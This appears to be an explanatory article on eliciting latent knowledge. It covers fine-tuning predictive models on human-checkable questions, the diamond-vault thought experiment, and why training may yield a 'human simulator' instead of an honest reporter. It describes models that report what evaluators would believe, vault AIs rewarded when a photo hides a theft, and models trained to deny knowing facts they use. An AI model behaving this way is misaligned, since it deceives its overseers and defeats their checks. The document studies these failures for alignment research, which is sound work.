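# Getting a predictive model to report what it knows by fine-tuning it on questions humans can check

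## Using knowledge to predict and reporting it when asked

A predictive model is a machine learning system trained to predict data, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. In learning to predict, the model can pick up information that its developers never gave it directly, and sometimes information that no person has. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model uses for prediction or action, whether or not it states that information when asked. The simplest proposed way to get a model to report this knowledge is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers fine-tune the model to correctly answer questions that people can check, then ask it questions that people can't check and hope the answers stay accurate.

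Whether they do depends on the difference between using a fact and reporting it, which everyday talk about "knowing" ignores. A system can use a fact without being able or inclined to report it.

### What training to predict builds

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes a loss, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. SGD then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

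The model learns facts in that loop only because they lower the loss. In the abstract of a talk, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment research group, gives the example of a video model that may infer the positions and velocities of objects because it needs them to predict the next frame.

Researchers can sometimes see a model use a fact that it doesn't output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before answering "Austin", the model internally represented that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas concepts for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model relied on Texas to reach its answer, though neither the question nor the answer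 mentioned it.

Predictive training doesn't automatically teach a model to report what it knows. It teaches the model to continue text, so when asked a question, the model outputs whatever tends to follow such a question in documents, which may be the correct answer or a popular mistake. If the model has worked out something that no document discusses, it has no written answer to imitate. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. The model may represent her thoughts in detail and still have no way to answer "What is Alice thinking?" Turning the representation into an answer takes extra machinery, a "last mile", and the model can predict Alice's words well without it.

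Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an edit changed Claude's answers about a passage but not the language in which it continued the text. The researchers had found a set of internal patterns in Claude, each corresponding to a word it could go on to output. They showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. All three tasks depend on the passage's language, and the edit affected only the first two. Without the edit, Claude names the language correctly. The experiment shows that continuing a text and answering questions about it can draw on partly separate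 routes through the network, but not how often those routes give conflicting results in an unedited model.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning runs the same loop on questions paired with good answers instead of miscellaneous text. SGD adjusts the parameters until the good answers become likely. The model starts with what it learned from prediction, so the examples don't have to teach it French or physics from scratch, and mainly have to change how the model uses that knowledge.

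Anthropic's 2026 work gives some evidence of this. The internal patterns already exist after predictive training, and the further training that turns the model into an assistant changes when they become active. In one test, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently without realising it. The patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" become active in the purely predictive model only once it starts to write a reply, but in the assistant they become active while it is still reading the user's message.

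The elicitation proposal is attractive because, if the model already has the knowledge, a fairly small amount of fine-tuning might get it to use that knowledge when answering questions. But fine-tuning reinforces the behaviour in its examples, and a model can learn a behaviour without learning to describe it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, while its score for explicitly reporting those constraints fell over the same training from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The reporting score was already near the bottom of the scale, and the model's self-reports held up better in another format, so the damage was to listing the rules on request and not to every kind of access.

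### The procedure

Christiano set the proposal out in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), where he called it the "naive training strategy". In order, it goes like this:

1. Train a model to predict, or to do some other task that requires a good picture of the world. (In Christiano's version the task is making money, and the training on questions runs alongside it.)
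2. Collect questions whose answers people can reliably verify. These are the checkable questions.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the verified answers.
4. Ask it everything else.

The reporter is the part that produces the answers. It can be the fine-tuned model itself. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, instead drew it as a second output "head" attached to the predictive model. The two heads share all the computation that works out what is going on, and then one produces the prediction and the other produces answers.

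Christiano illustrates what he wants from step 4 with a stock purchase. Suppose an AI buys shares because it expects a merger announcement, and it expects the merger because it has inferred that executives of the two companies have been in talks for a month. He wants the AI to tell him about both the merger and the talks. He is asking about the world, not for an explanation of the AI's decision. If the AI uses any knowledge to do its task well, he wants it to use that knowledge to answer questions well too.

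That restriction excludes a different, well-known kind of gap. When Anthropic examined how Claude adds 36 and 59, the researchers found two computations running in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard method of carrying the 1. The unreported fact in that case concerns the model's own workings, whereas the naive strategy is meant to get the model to report facts like the merger.

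The first three steps are ordinary machine learning, though laborious. Only the fourth is uncertain, because there are no verified answers to train on or to grade with. Christiano hoped it would work because a model might naturally learn to answer honestly to the best of its ability. There could be a simple way to translate its picture of the world into language, and good training data would reward that translation. But he worried that a model might also naturally learn to predict what a human would answer.

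### A French sentence and an empty cell

Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) described a way to test the proposal using translation. The experiment would start with a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that has learned to predict both English and French text without seeing many translations between them. Such a model handles French well and can write in English. Researchers would then try to train it to answer questions in English about French sentences, such as what a word means in context, whether another reading is plausible, and how the speaker feels about the subject.

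We can reasonably expect such a model to have something to report. Anthropic later found that when Claude was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, then put the result into the language of the question. A model that works this way represents at least some of the meaning of a French sentence in a form it can also use to produce English.

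Suppose the people training the model know no French. They can use a grammar book to check answers about grammar and a dictionary to check what words and short phrases literally mean. But they can't judge tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad, except from the literal meanings. Christiano laid this situation out as a grid.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses to make predictions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
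| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick means that training has selected for the model to use that knowledge in that way. The whole top row has ticks because predicting French text well takes all three kinds of knowledge. Tone matters because an angry letter and a sad one continue differently, so a model that ignored it would predict less accurately. In the bottom row, fine-tuning supplies the ticks for grammar and definitions, but nobody can supply the one for tone. The question is whether SGD, in selecting for the other five uses, also produces a model that reports what it knows about tone when asked.

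Christiano credits this framing to a talk by John Schulman, a machine learning researcher then at OpenAI, who suggested that generalization may be more likely when it amounts to completing a grid like this one. This is somewhat plausible because the model has already learned to use knowledge of tone and to report two other kinds of knowledge, so the missing cell, reporting on tone, combines two things it can do. But the network might learn to report on grammar and to report on definitions as two separate tricks, rather than learning "report what you know" as one reusable skill.

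Translation is only a stand-in for the case Christiano had in mind. He gave a second grid for that case, with columns that sort questions by how well people can answer them.

| | People answer quickly | People answer with careful thought | Careful people err, but very thorough analysis catches the error | People never get it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the information for other tasks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
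| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

The table has an added middle row because people can often recognise the right sort of answer when they can't judge whether it is true. Someone who knows no French can tell that "the speaker seems sad" is the right sort of answer to a question about tone, and can train the model to give similar answers. This training rules out nonsense but leaves two candidates in the last column, accurate answers and convincing inventions.

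The second grid also shows why Christiano wanted only a handful of columns. Machine learning usually generalizes best from many varied examples, which developers can have within each column. But there are only a few jumps between columns, each to a new kind of question, and the last is to questions whose answers humans can't check.

His main doubt about the analogy was that training data often contains text in which people honestly answer questions about French sentences, but rarely text in which people bluff expertly about French. A model might therefore answer questions about tone by imitating what it has read, which it couldn't do for questions no human has ever answered. He suggested games as a cleaner test. For example, a model that plays StarCraft would have to explain the state of play without having trained on any text about StarCraft. He also doubted the split into grammar, definitions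 and tone, which may not resemble the split between what people can and can't answer. This worried him less, because experiments could show what generalization depends on, and researchers could then ask whether questions humans can't answer are a special category at all.

Christiano guessed that training on only two categories would not carry over to the third, and he put the chance of a strong positive result for the project as a whole at perhaps 50%. In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, one reader put the chance of a negative result above 80%.

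### Three ways to get a wrong answer

Suppose the fine-tuned model reads a furious French letter and answers that the writer is sad. This answer could have three different causes.

The model may never have learned the cues that separate anger from sadness in French, which makes its predictions less accurate. The remedy is more data or a larger model.

Or the model may have the knowledge but fail to report it. It predicts the next lines of angry letters well, so it is using the tone, but it doesn't report the tone when asked. This may be partly because it hasn't learned what the question means. Christiano pointed out in the comment thread that a model that has seen no examples of people discussing tone in this way doesn't necessarily have a mapping from its internal representation to the words people want.

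The remaining possibility is that the model represents the writer as angry but still outputs "sad", perhaps because training favoured answers that satisfy an evaluator who reads the letter with a dictionary.

Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish between a model that lacks knowledge and one that has it but doesn't report it. The translation experiment accounts for missing knowledge by counting only domains where the model's predictions already show competence. It tests whether the machinery for "reporting what it knows", in Christiano's phrase, carries over along with the abilities.

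There is now good evidence that a failure to report is common even for dull facts that nobody has any reason to hide. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 language models on each. They put two kinds of task to every model. One gave it the original article text up to the point where the fact appears, and either let the model complete the sentence or asked for the fact there and then. The other asked about the fact cold, in four questions: two phrasings in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. With *g*(*q*) as the share of a model's gradable responses to *q* that are correct, their definitions are:

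- the model *encodes* a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the in-context tasks;
- the model *knows* a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four of the cold questions.

This comes close to measuring the two rows of Christiano's first grid, since predictive training rewards completing an article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. One definition requires one success and the other requires four. That difference must explain some of the gap, but it can't easily explain two other results. Models that failed to produce the answer to a reversed question (such as who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, when the source text starts from Oasis) had no special trouble picking the answer from a list. Letting models reason before answering also recovered 40–65% of the facts they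 encoded but did not directly know, compared with 5–20% of the facts they didn't encode.

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with single words. They gave six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) definitions and asked for the words. Given a definition of unilateralism, one model answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. But it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every ordering, and produced it 20 times out of 20 once the prompt added that the word begins with *u*. When the researchers rejected its answer and gave it the option of saying it did not know the word, it said so. On English items that a model had failed 21 times, giving the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with simply trying again. The researchers concede that the hint may help the model search among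 words that fit the definition rather than retrieve one it had stored, so some of these successes may be good guesses. The models' statements about their own state also did not distinguish words they could recognise from words they couldn't, which matters more for anyone relying on such reports.

Asking a model the same question more times doesn't always produce the true answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the internal activity of three models to score candidate answers to factual questions. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced the true answer in 1,000 tries.

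False reports are harder to identify, because calling a report false in this sense requires showing what the model represents. Christiano and colleagues proposed a strict standard for a clear case. The model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong about something concrete, and it must know that the answer is wrong. This knowledge is most plausible when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. Their example is a security system that predicts its camera will keep showing a diamond because a convincing fake has replaced the real one, yet answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there. Their working criterion for knowledge was that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and that this tracking is why the model achieves a lower loss, though they did not claim to have a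 formal definition.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models deliberately trained to use a piece of information while denying that they have it. One model gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The most effective way to extract the secret was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, which in effect turns the question back into a prediction task. These models show that a network can use a fact and still deny knowing it, but because they were trained to deny it, they are not evidence that fine-tuning on honest, checkable answers would produce the same behavior by accident.

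### Where the idea came from

The problem took about eighteen months to reach its present form. In June 2020, Christiano defined information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on what they can check would provide it anyway. He called everything else inaccessible and expected AI systems to accumulate a lot of it. His essay already raised the central worry that a model trained to give credible answers about inaccessible information could learn to work out which answer would please its trainers.

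Later that year he reframed the problem as translation, using Klingon to represent a language with plenty of text but no bilingual speakers. A model could become fluent in both Klingon and English, but nobody could judge which of two English translations was better. Hiring better-informed people solves this problem for French, but not for knowledge that only the model has.

The two 2021 posts followed in June and July. Christiano had avoided the naive strategy in his own work because he feared what it would teach models, and he wrote it up partly because many people seemed to be counting on it. By his account, a large share of the machine learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly, given a suitable training strategy, while many alignment researchers thought this was hopeless. In the July post, he proposed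 an experiment to both groups.

In the Alignment Research Center's December 2021 report, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu treated fine-tuning on easy questions as the baseline, the first thing anyone would try, and looked for a single coherent scenario in which it fails. The center's announcement of the report described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report calls a reporter that has learned this mapping a direct translator. A direct translator answers every checkable question correctly, but so does a human simulator, a reporter that answers as a human evaluator would.

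## Why correct training answers can produce two different reporters

Training on correct answers could produce either a direct translator or a human simulator, because both reporters would give those answers. Christiano and colleagues explained the difference with a story about a diamond in a vault.

### The guarded diamond

The vault is full of sensors, locks and traps that no person could coordinate by hand, so an AI runs it. The AI's core is a predictive model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to copy their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage the second model scores highest.

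This search rewards any actions that keep a diamond on camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond to the lens. The AI may be able to stop him, but actions that let him steal the diamond score just as well. But the predictive model has to take the photo into account to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has left with the real one.

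So the owners attach a reporter and train it to answer questions about runs in which a weaker AI operates the vault, using plans simple enough for people to follow. When this AI tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily enough for anyone to notice. Suppose the question is always "Is the diamond still in the room?"

| What happens | What people see | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
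| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes up a crooked photo | An obvious photo | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes up a perfect photo | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include correct answers for the first three situations but not for the perfect photo, because the people supplying the answers would wrongly say "yes".

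Christiano and colleagues described how each reporter works inside by assuming that the predictive model and the people each reason with their own Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Real neural networks are messier, but the researchers saw no reason why that would make honest reporting easier.

The direct translator computes the human variables from the model's. Suppose the people have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the model has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The translator finds the diamond among those points and sets the human variable to match. The human simulator takes only the footage and the action sequence from the model, works out what a person who saw them would infer, and reports that. In the researchers' terms, the translator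 gives what the person *should* believe and the simulator gives what the person *would* believe.

The simulator is an example of what *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* calls the instrumental policy, which answers well only because good answers lower the loss. Replacing "predict the human's answer" with another training target doesn't remove the problem, because a model can learn to game that target too. It will then answer badly wherever people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

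### The two reporters as formulas

Christiano wrote the same contrast in symbols in 2021. A person's picture of the world has these parts:

- *S* is the set of histories the person can imagine. Each history *s* is a full course of events, including where the diamond and the thief are at every moment.
- *P* gives the probability of each history before the person has observed anything. It covers both how things start out and how they tend to change.
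- Ω is the set of possible observations, and *O*(*s*) is what the person would observe if history *s* took place.
- Answer(*q*, *p*) takes a question *q* and a probability distribution *p* over histories, and gives an answer in words.

A person who observes ω and reasons perfectly will then say:

HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω))

The inner term means that the person discards every history that would have looked different from ω and rescales the probabilities of the rest so they add up to one.

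The AI has its own histories *S*′, probabilities *P*′ and observation rule *O*′, but the observations are the same. If a map *c* turns each of the AI's histories into the matching human one, the direct translator's answer is:

IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω)))

An example with made-up numbers shows how the two formulas can give different answers. Suppose a person considers three histories: the diamond stays put (probability 0.95), a thief leaves an empty pedestal (0.0499), or a thief leaves a perfect photo (0.0001). The camera shows a diamond, which rules out the empty pedestal. The probability that the diamond is still there is then 0.95 ÷ 0.9501, or about 99.99%, so HumanAnswer is "yes". The observation also includes a log of the vault's actions, with a long run of motor commands that the person can't interpret. In the AI's model, those commands almost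 always let somebody reach the lens, so *P*′ gives the photo a probability of 98%. The map *c* matches this to the human history with the photo, so IntendedAnswer is "no".

The simulator also connects the AI's histories to human ones, but only through the footage. Christiano wrote this map as *c*\*(*s*′) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O*′(*s*′)), which means generating what the camera would show and then predicting what a person would conclude from it. The simulator therefore gives the same answer for any two worlds that look the same on camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes such a pair, for which the simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the translator answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

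### When the model's concepts don't match human ones

The map *c* may be hard to build. An AI might represent the world as small parts that drift together and apart, where people see solid, countable objects. Then *c* needs rules for when a cluster of parts is one object. Or the AI might sort plants into groups that mix some trees with other plants.

Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing. In the standard example, the AI represents the world as atoms, while people think in rigid bodies. The AI's concepts can also be more abstract than people's. For example, it might predict social trends from principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. The researchers worried most about messy mismatches, where much of a network's computation doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

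Even a perfect *c* loses information. If the AI models bacteria and the person doesn't, *c* drops the bacteria and keeps only "Alice is sick". Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, because the lost information might include a threat, such as tiny machines that could overpower people. He later decided it was probably tolerable, because an event people can't understand is only a problem if it has consequences they do understand, and they can ask about those.

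A human concept may also be wrong. Suppose people believe that a bad air called miasma causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. If they have flu, Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, they would want it to say that miasma was absent, even if the guests looked just as ill. A human simulator would say that miasma was present in both cases. The researchers wouldn't count a failure here against a training method, because they count only unambiguously wrong answers, and the idea of miasma is too vague to produce one.

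The mismatch can make the translator hard to learn, because the translator needs *c*, which may be very long, while the simulator needs only the person's own *P* and *O*.

### One wrong label in a hundred

Suppose the trainers collect 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong in a predictable way. In each of those 100 cases, a photo covers the lens, and the labeller doesn't notice and records that the diamond is there. The direct translator's answers differ from those 100 labels, while the human simulator predicts the labeller's mistakes and matches all 10,000.

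The simulator therefore has a lower loss. If each reporter gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01, each label it matches adds about 0.01 to its loss and each label it misses adds about 4.6. The total loss is about 560 for the translator and about 100 for the simulator. Making both reporters more confident would widen the gap, since each miss would add more to the translator's loss.

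The simulator gains an advantage only if the errors are predictable. If 100 labels were wrong because of random typing slips, the simulator couldn't predict them, and both reporters would miss all 100. A larger dataset doesn't help if the error rate stays the same. A million answers with 1% predictable errors would contain 10,000 errors, giving the simulator 100 times the advantage it would get from 100 predictable errors, while any built-in preference for the translator would not grow.

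*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It describes training with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs showing how the facts of a situation, an agent's decisions and its reward affect one another. It calls an agent "robustly capable" if the agent behaves optimally for its reward however conditions change. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers the evaluator believes. (The term is broader than "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be a machine.) The result follows closely from the definition, since an agent that loses reward on 100 predictable evaluator errors isn't optimal. Actual training stops short of the optimum, so the theorem shows that these errors push a model towards simulating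 the evaluator, but not how far.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the error rate in the labels has to be well below 1 in 10,000 if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, and around 1 in a billion if training takes a billion examples. They still thought bad labels were easier to address than the problem that remains when the labels are perfect, because trainers have several ways to deal with bad labels.

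Trainers could stop rewarding exact imitation. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that a correct answer can usually be worded in many ways, so a model that has to match the human's wording needs to predict the human even when every label is true. Christiano replied that trainers could penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. Trainers could also have an AI critic point out how labels might be wrong, then discard the doubtful ones. They could also find and recheck the few examples that have an unusual influence on the reporter.

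A labelling error gives the simulator an advantage only if the model can detect it. If a labeller miscounts the chairs in a room because one is hidden, and the model can't tell that the chair is there either, the error doesn't favour the simulator.

### When every label is right

With perfect labels, both reporters have the same loss. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if the engineer is right about every training example, the model may learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. These predictions match until the model is given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

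Friedl and colleagues' main theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method is indifferent between all agents that do equally well in training. The method may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The theorem assumes that the agent and the developers share the same variables, so the ambiguity arises even without an ontology mismatch. But the result depends heavily on the indifference assumption, and SGD isn't indifferent, because it finds some solutions far more readily than others. The theorem therefore shows that behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest agent, not that a simulator is likely.

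Better-informed labellers don't settle which reporter training produces either. Christiano and colleagues considered having a trusted operator run the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would get the label wrong. One that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all 100, would match the label but still fail when the AI uses a weakness that no person could think of.

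When both reporters have the same training loss, which one the model learns depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Astral Codex Ten compares the choice to a coin flip, which fairly describes how well people can currently predict it, but the algorithm's bias makes some outcomes more likely than others. Researchers have argued about three such biases in particular.

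#### Simplicity

Learning algorithms tend to find simple rules before complicated ones. One way to make this precise is to count the bits needed to describe a rule and halve its prior probability for each extra bit. The 100 predictable errors in the example above give the simulator an advantage of about 660 bits, so the translator would have to be that much simpler to be equally probable.

The translator's length grows with the distance between human concepts and the model's, while the simulator's length depends only on the people it simulates. To count the people in a room, a translator has to do more work if the model represents molecules instead of rigid bodies, and more again if it represents atoms or fields. So the translator may not be simpler, even though it only needs a way to find each human concept in the model and the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason.

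Christiano and colleagues gave an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead by fixed rules. The "people" in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They know objects by their behaviour, such as one that always has a count of 5 and moves diagonally. The predictive model tracks every cell. To report one of these objects, the translator must store its exact pattern of cells, which takes a description whose length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, which takes fewer extra bits as the objects get larger. If the objects are large enough, the simulator can be the simpler reporter.

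#### Computing cost

A learner may also favour rules that take little computation. This seems to make the translator more likely to be learned, because the predictive model has already computed where the diamond is and the translator only has to look it up. The simulator must process the person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question.

However, the translator's advantage may not last. In a model with ten trillion variables, the translator might have to consult a great many of them to look something up. The simulator's task could also be fairly easy on the training cases. Some inferences, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, are practically impossible for both reporters and so wouldn't favour either. Christiano and colleagues found this argument more hopeful than the one from simplicity, because a cleverly chosen dataset might give the translator a large enough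 advantage. They tried turning both preferences into explicit penalties on the reporter, and found a possible counterexample to each.

#### Reuse

The predictive model may already contain machinery for predicting people, and a model trained on human text certainly does. The simulator can then reuse this machinery, and only has to locate the part that predicts what the labeller will write. The translator may need new machinery to connect the model's concepts to words.

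Christiano illustrated this with invented numbers. In his example, the model's picture of the world takes a trillion bits, the translator adds 10,000, and the simulator adds 1,000. The 9,000-bit difference is tiny next to a trillion, but under the halving rule it makes the simulator 2^9,000 times as probable.

### The optimists' case

Optimists reply that "answer honestly" is the more natural rule for the model to learn, since it may only have to put into words what it already understands. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight.

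A preference for simplicity excludes many strange rules. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI trained not to kill people, which could in theory have learned "don't kill humans except on May 18, 2025". Nobody expects this, because the exception makes the rule longer without improving its fit to the training data. But this argument doesn't apply to the human simulator, because "say what a person would conclude" is itself a short, general rule, not the honest reporter's rule with an exception added.

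A stronger argument is that the translation may already exist inside the model. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the problem with Christiano, discussed this in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). A world model that includes people has to contain a lot of information about language, such as what "diamond" refers to. An honest reporter could use that information instead of learning it again, and the simulator's 9,000-bit advantage would disappear. Hubinger thought this was "very plausibly" true, but gave two ways it could fail. The model might represent people at the level of neurons, with nothing like a dictionary for a reporter to read. Or it might represent human language use together with human mistakes, so that the simplest way to copy the language use would also copy the mistakes, and the resulting reporter would behave just like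 a simulator.

Current language models seem closer to the second situation than to the first. They learn mainly from text that people wrote, and Anthropic's finding that Claude uses shared features for the same idea in several languages suggests that they have concepts that connect easily to words. That should make a translator easy to learn. But these models also learn to predict what people write, including their mistakes, which makes the simulator easy to learn too. So the fact that a translation exists removes one reason to expect the simulator, but it doesn't give a reason to expect the translator.

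The two camps are also partly answering different questions. Christiano and colleagues applied a worst-case standard, which rejects a method for a single plausible failure. That standard is a poor measure of how often the failure would occur, so an optimist can accept every one of their counterexamples and still expect ordinary training to produce honest reporters. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

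### Christiano's three-step repair

Before the report on the diamond, Christiano proposed a way to remove the advantage that the simulator gets from reuse. He warned that few of the details were likely to survive, but the proposal shows what a solution would have to do.

The first step is to make the translator offset its own complexity. The model has two output heads, one meant to be the translator and the other the simulator. Training sets the model's parameters in two stages. The first stage fixes both heads and the part of the world model that doesn't concern people. The second sets the rest, including how people behave, on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of reliable training answers. This is like drawing random models of people until one makes the heads agree.

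This condition carries a lot of information. The translator head already uses language correctly, so the heads can agree only if the people in the model also use language correctly. If just one in 2^10,000 randomly drawn models of people would do that, the condition saves 10,000 bits that the model would otherwise have spent on describing people. Writing *N* for the trillion bits of the world model, and supposing that half of them go into each stage, the total is:

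(*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) = *N* + 1,000

A model with only a simulator also costs *N* + 1,000 bits. So the first step can at best produce a tie.

The second step is meant to break that tie in the translator's favour. The trainers label data in two ways. In the simple method, a person on the scene answers the question. In the complex method, the trainers combine camera footage, many people's answers and help from AI systems. For the agreement condition, they use a small dataset containing only cases that the simple method labels correctly. The model's main head has to fit a larger dataset, which also includes cases that only the complex method labels correctly. This rules out a simulator of the simple method, because it would get those cases wrong.

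A simulator of the complex method would still fit. Christiano supposed that it would take 2,000 bits, because a model would find it hard to predict a labelling process that involves other AI systems as large as itself. The main possibilities then cost:

| Main head, second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator, simple simulator | 11,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 |
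| Translator, complex simulator | 12,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Complex simulator, complex simulator | 2,000 | 0 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Complex simulator, simple simulator | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 | over *N* + 1,000 |

The translator comes out ahead, but the margin depends on the invented figures. In the last row, for example, Christiano had to assume that agreement between the two simulators is unsurprising and therefore saves few bits. He called the set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

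The third step is to make the training answers accurate enough that training never penalizes the translator. This relies on the precautions against bad labels described above, and on not collecting data where a capable adversary is trying to mislead the labellers.

### What Hubinger found

Hubinger analysed the first step as a contest in which a defender proposes a training preference and an attacker looks for a model that mimics people and that the preference favours over an honest one. The honest model turns a question into a logical statement and looks up whether it follows from its picture of the world. The mimic treats the question as a string of characters and looks up what a person would say in reply.

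The first step works only if the model separates its parameters for people from those for everything else. Specifying that division may take additional bits, which Christiano's total doesn't include.

The agreement condition is also too powerful. It lets a model impose any requirement on its second-stage parameters using no more bits than it takes to state the requirement, and a mimic can use this as well as an honest model can. A mimic could require that its world model be free of contradictions and save many bits that way. The honest model could add the same requirement. But if freedom from contradiction already fixes some of the facts about language, then the agreement between heads saves fewer bits than before and no longer offsets all the bits needed to specify the translator.

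The most damaging version of this attack uses the training data. A mimic can include a requirement that its world model predict one half of each training input from the other half. This short requirement could determine most of the world model, including nearly everything about language, which would leave almost nothing for the translator to save.

Hubinger tried to block this attack by checking agreement on all possible inputs instead of only those in the dataset. But an honest answer should differ from a human answer when the person doesn't understand the situation, so the check has to skip those inputs. That requires a test for whether the person ought to understand, and specifying the test takes bits too. It also creates a loophole Hubinger called "rocks for brains", in which a model satisfies the condition by representing people as understanding nothing, so that the check skips every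 input. This is so easy to do that the condition rules out hardly anything and saves hardly any bits.

The model can also save bits by representing people who avoid complicated situations. For example, a person who lived for a million years might behave in ways that take many bits to describe. The model can leave out that behavior by representing people who never choose to live that long, and the training data would never contradict it.

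Hubinger considered the training-data attack essentially fatal to Christiano's version and "rocks for brains" essentially fatal to the modified one. Some of the other problems looked easier. Dividing the parameters might have little drawback if the network can grow as needed, and a change to the sampling procedure reduces the benefit of avoiding complicated situations, though only by a factor of two. For "rocks for brains", Hubinger suggested checking agreement only on basic facts about the world, if someone could define these without referring to a model of people. The analysis assumes a model that reasons by logical deduction and fits its training data perfectly, so neither the attacks nor the fixes apply directly to an ordinary neural network.

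A commenter on the critique raised a different difficulty, which is that many questions have no single honest answer. If someone asks how to design a chair, an honest reporter has to choose among many true statements, and choosing well requires knowing what the person values. Answering honestly then starts to resemble predicting people. Christiano replied that trainers could start with narrow factual questions and use those answers to build answers to open-ended ones, and that other problems were more likely to make the approach fail first.

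One such problem would remain even if every patch worked. The repair targets a simulator that reuses the model's existing machinery for predicting people. When the model's concepts are far from human ones, a simulator that builds a model of people from scratch may still be simpler than the translator, because it doesn't need the map *c*. Christiano examined that case soon afterwards and concluded that his algorithm probably wouldn't handle it. This is partly why he and his colleagues later built their main example around mismatched concepts instead of reuse.

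## How to test reporting on a kind of question left out of training

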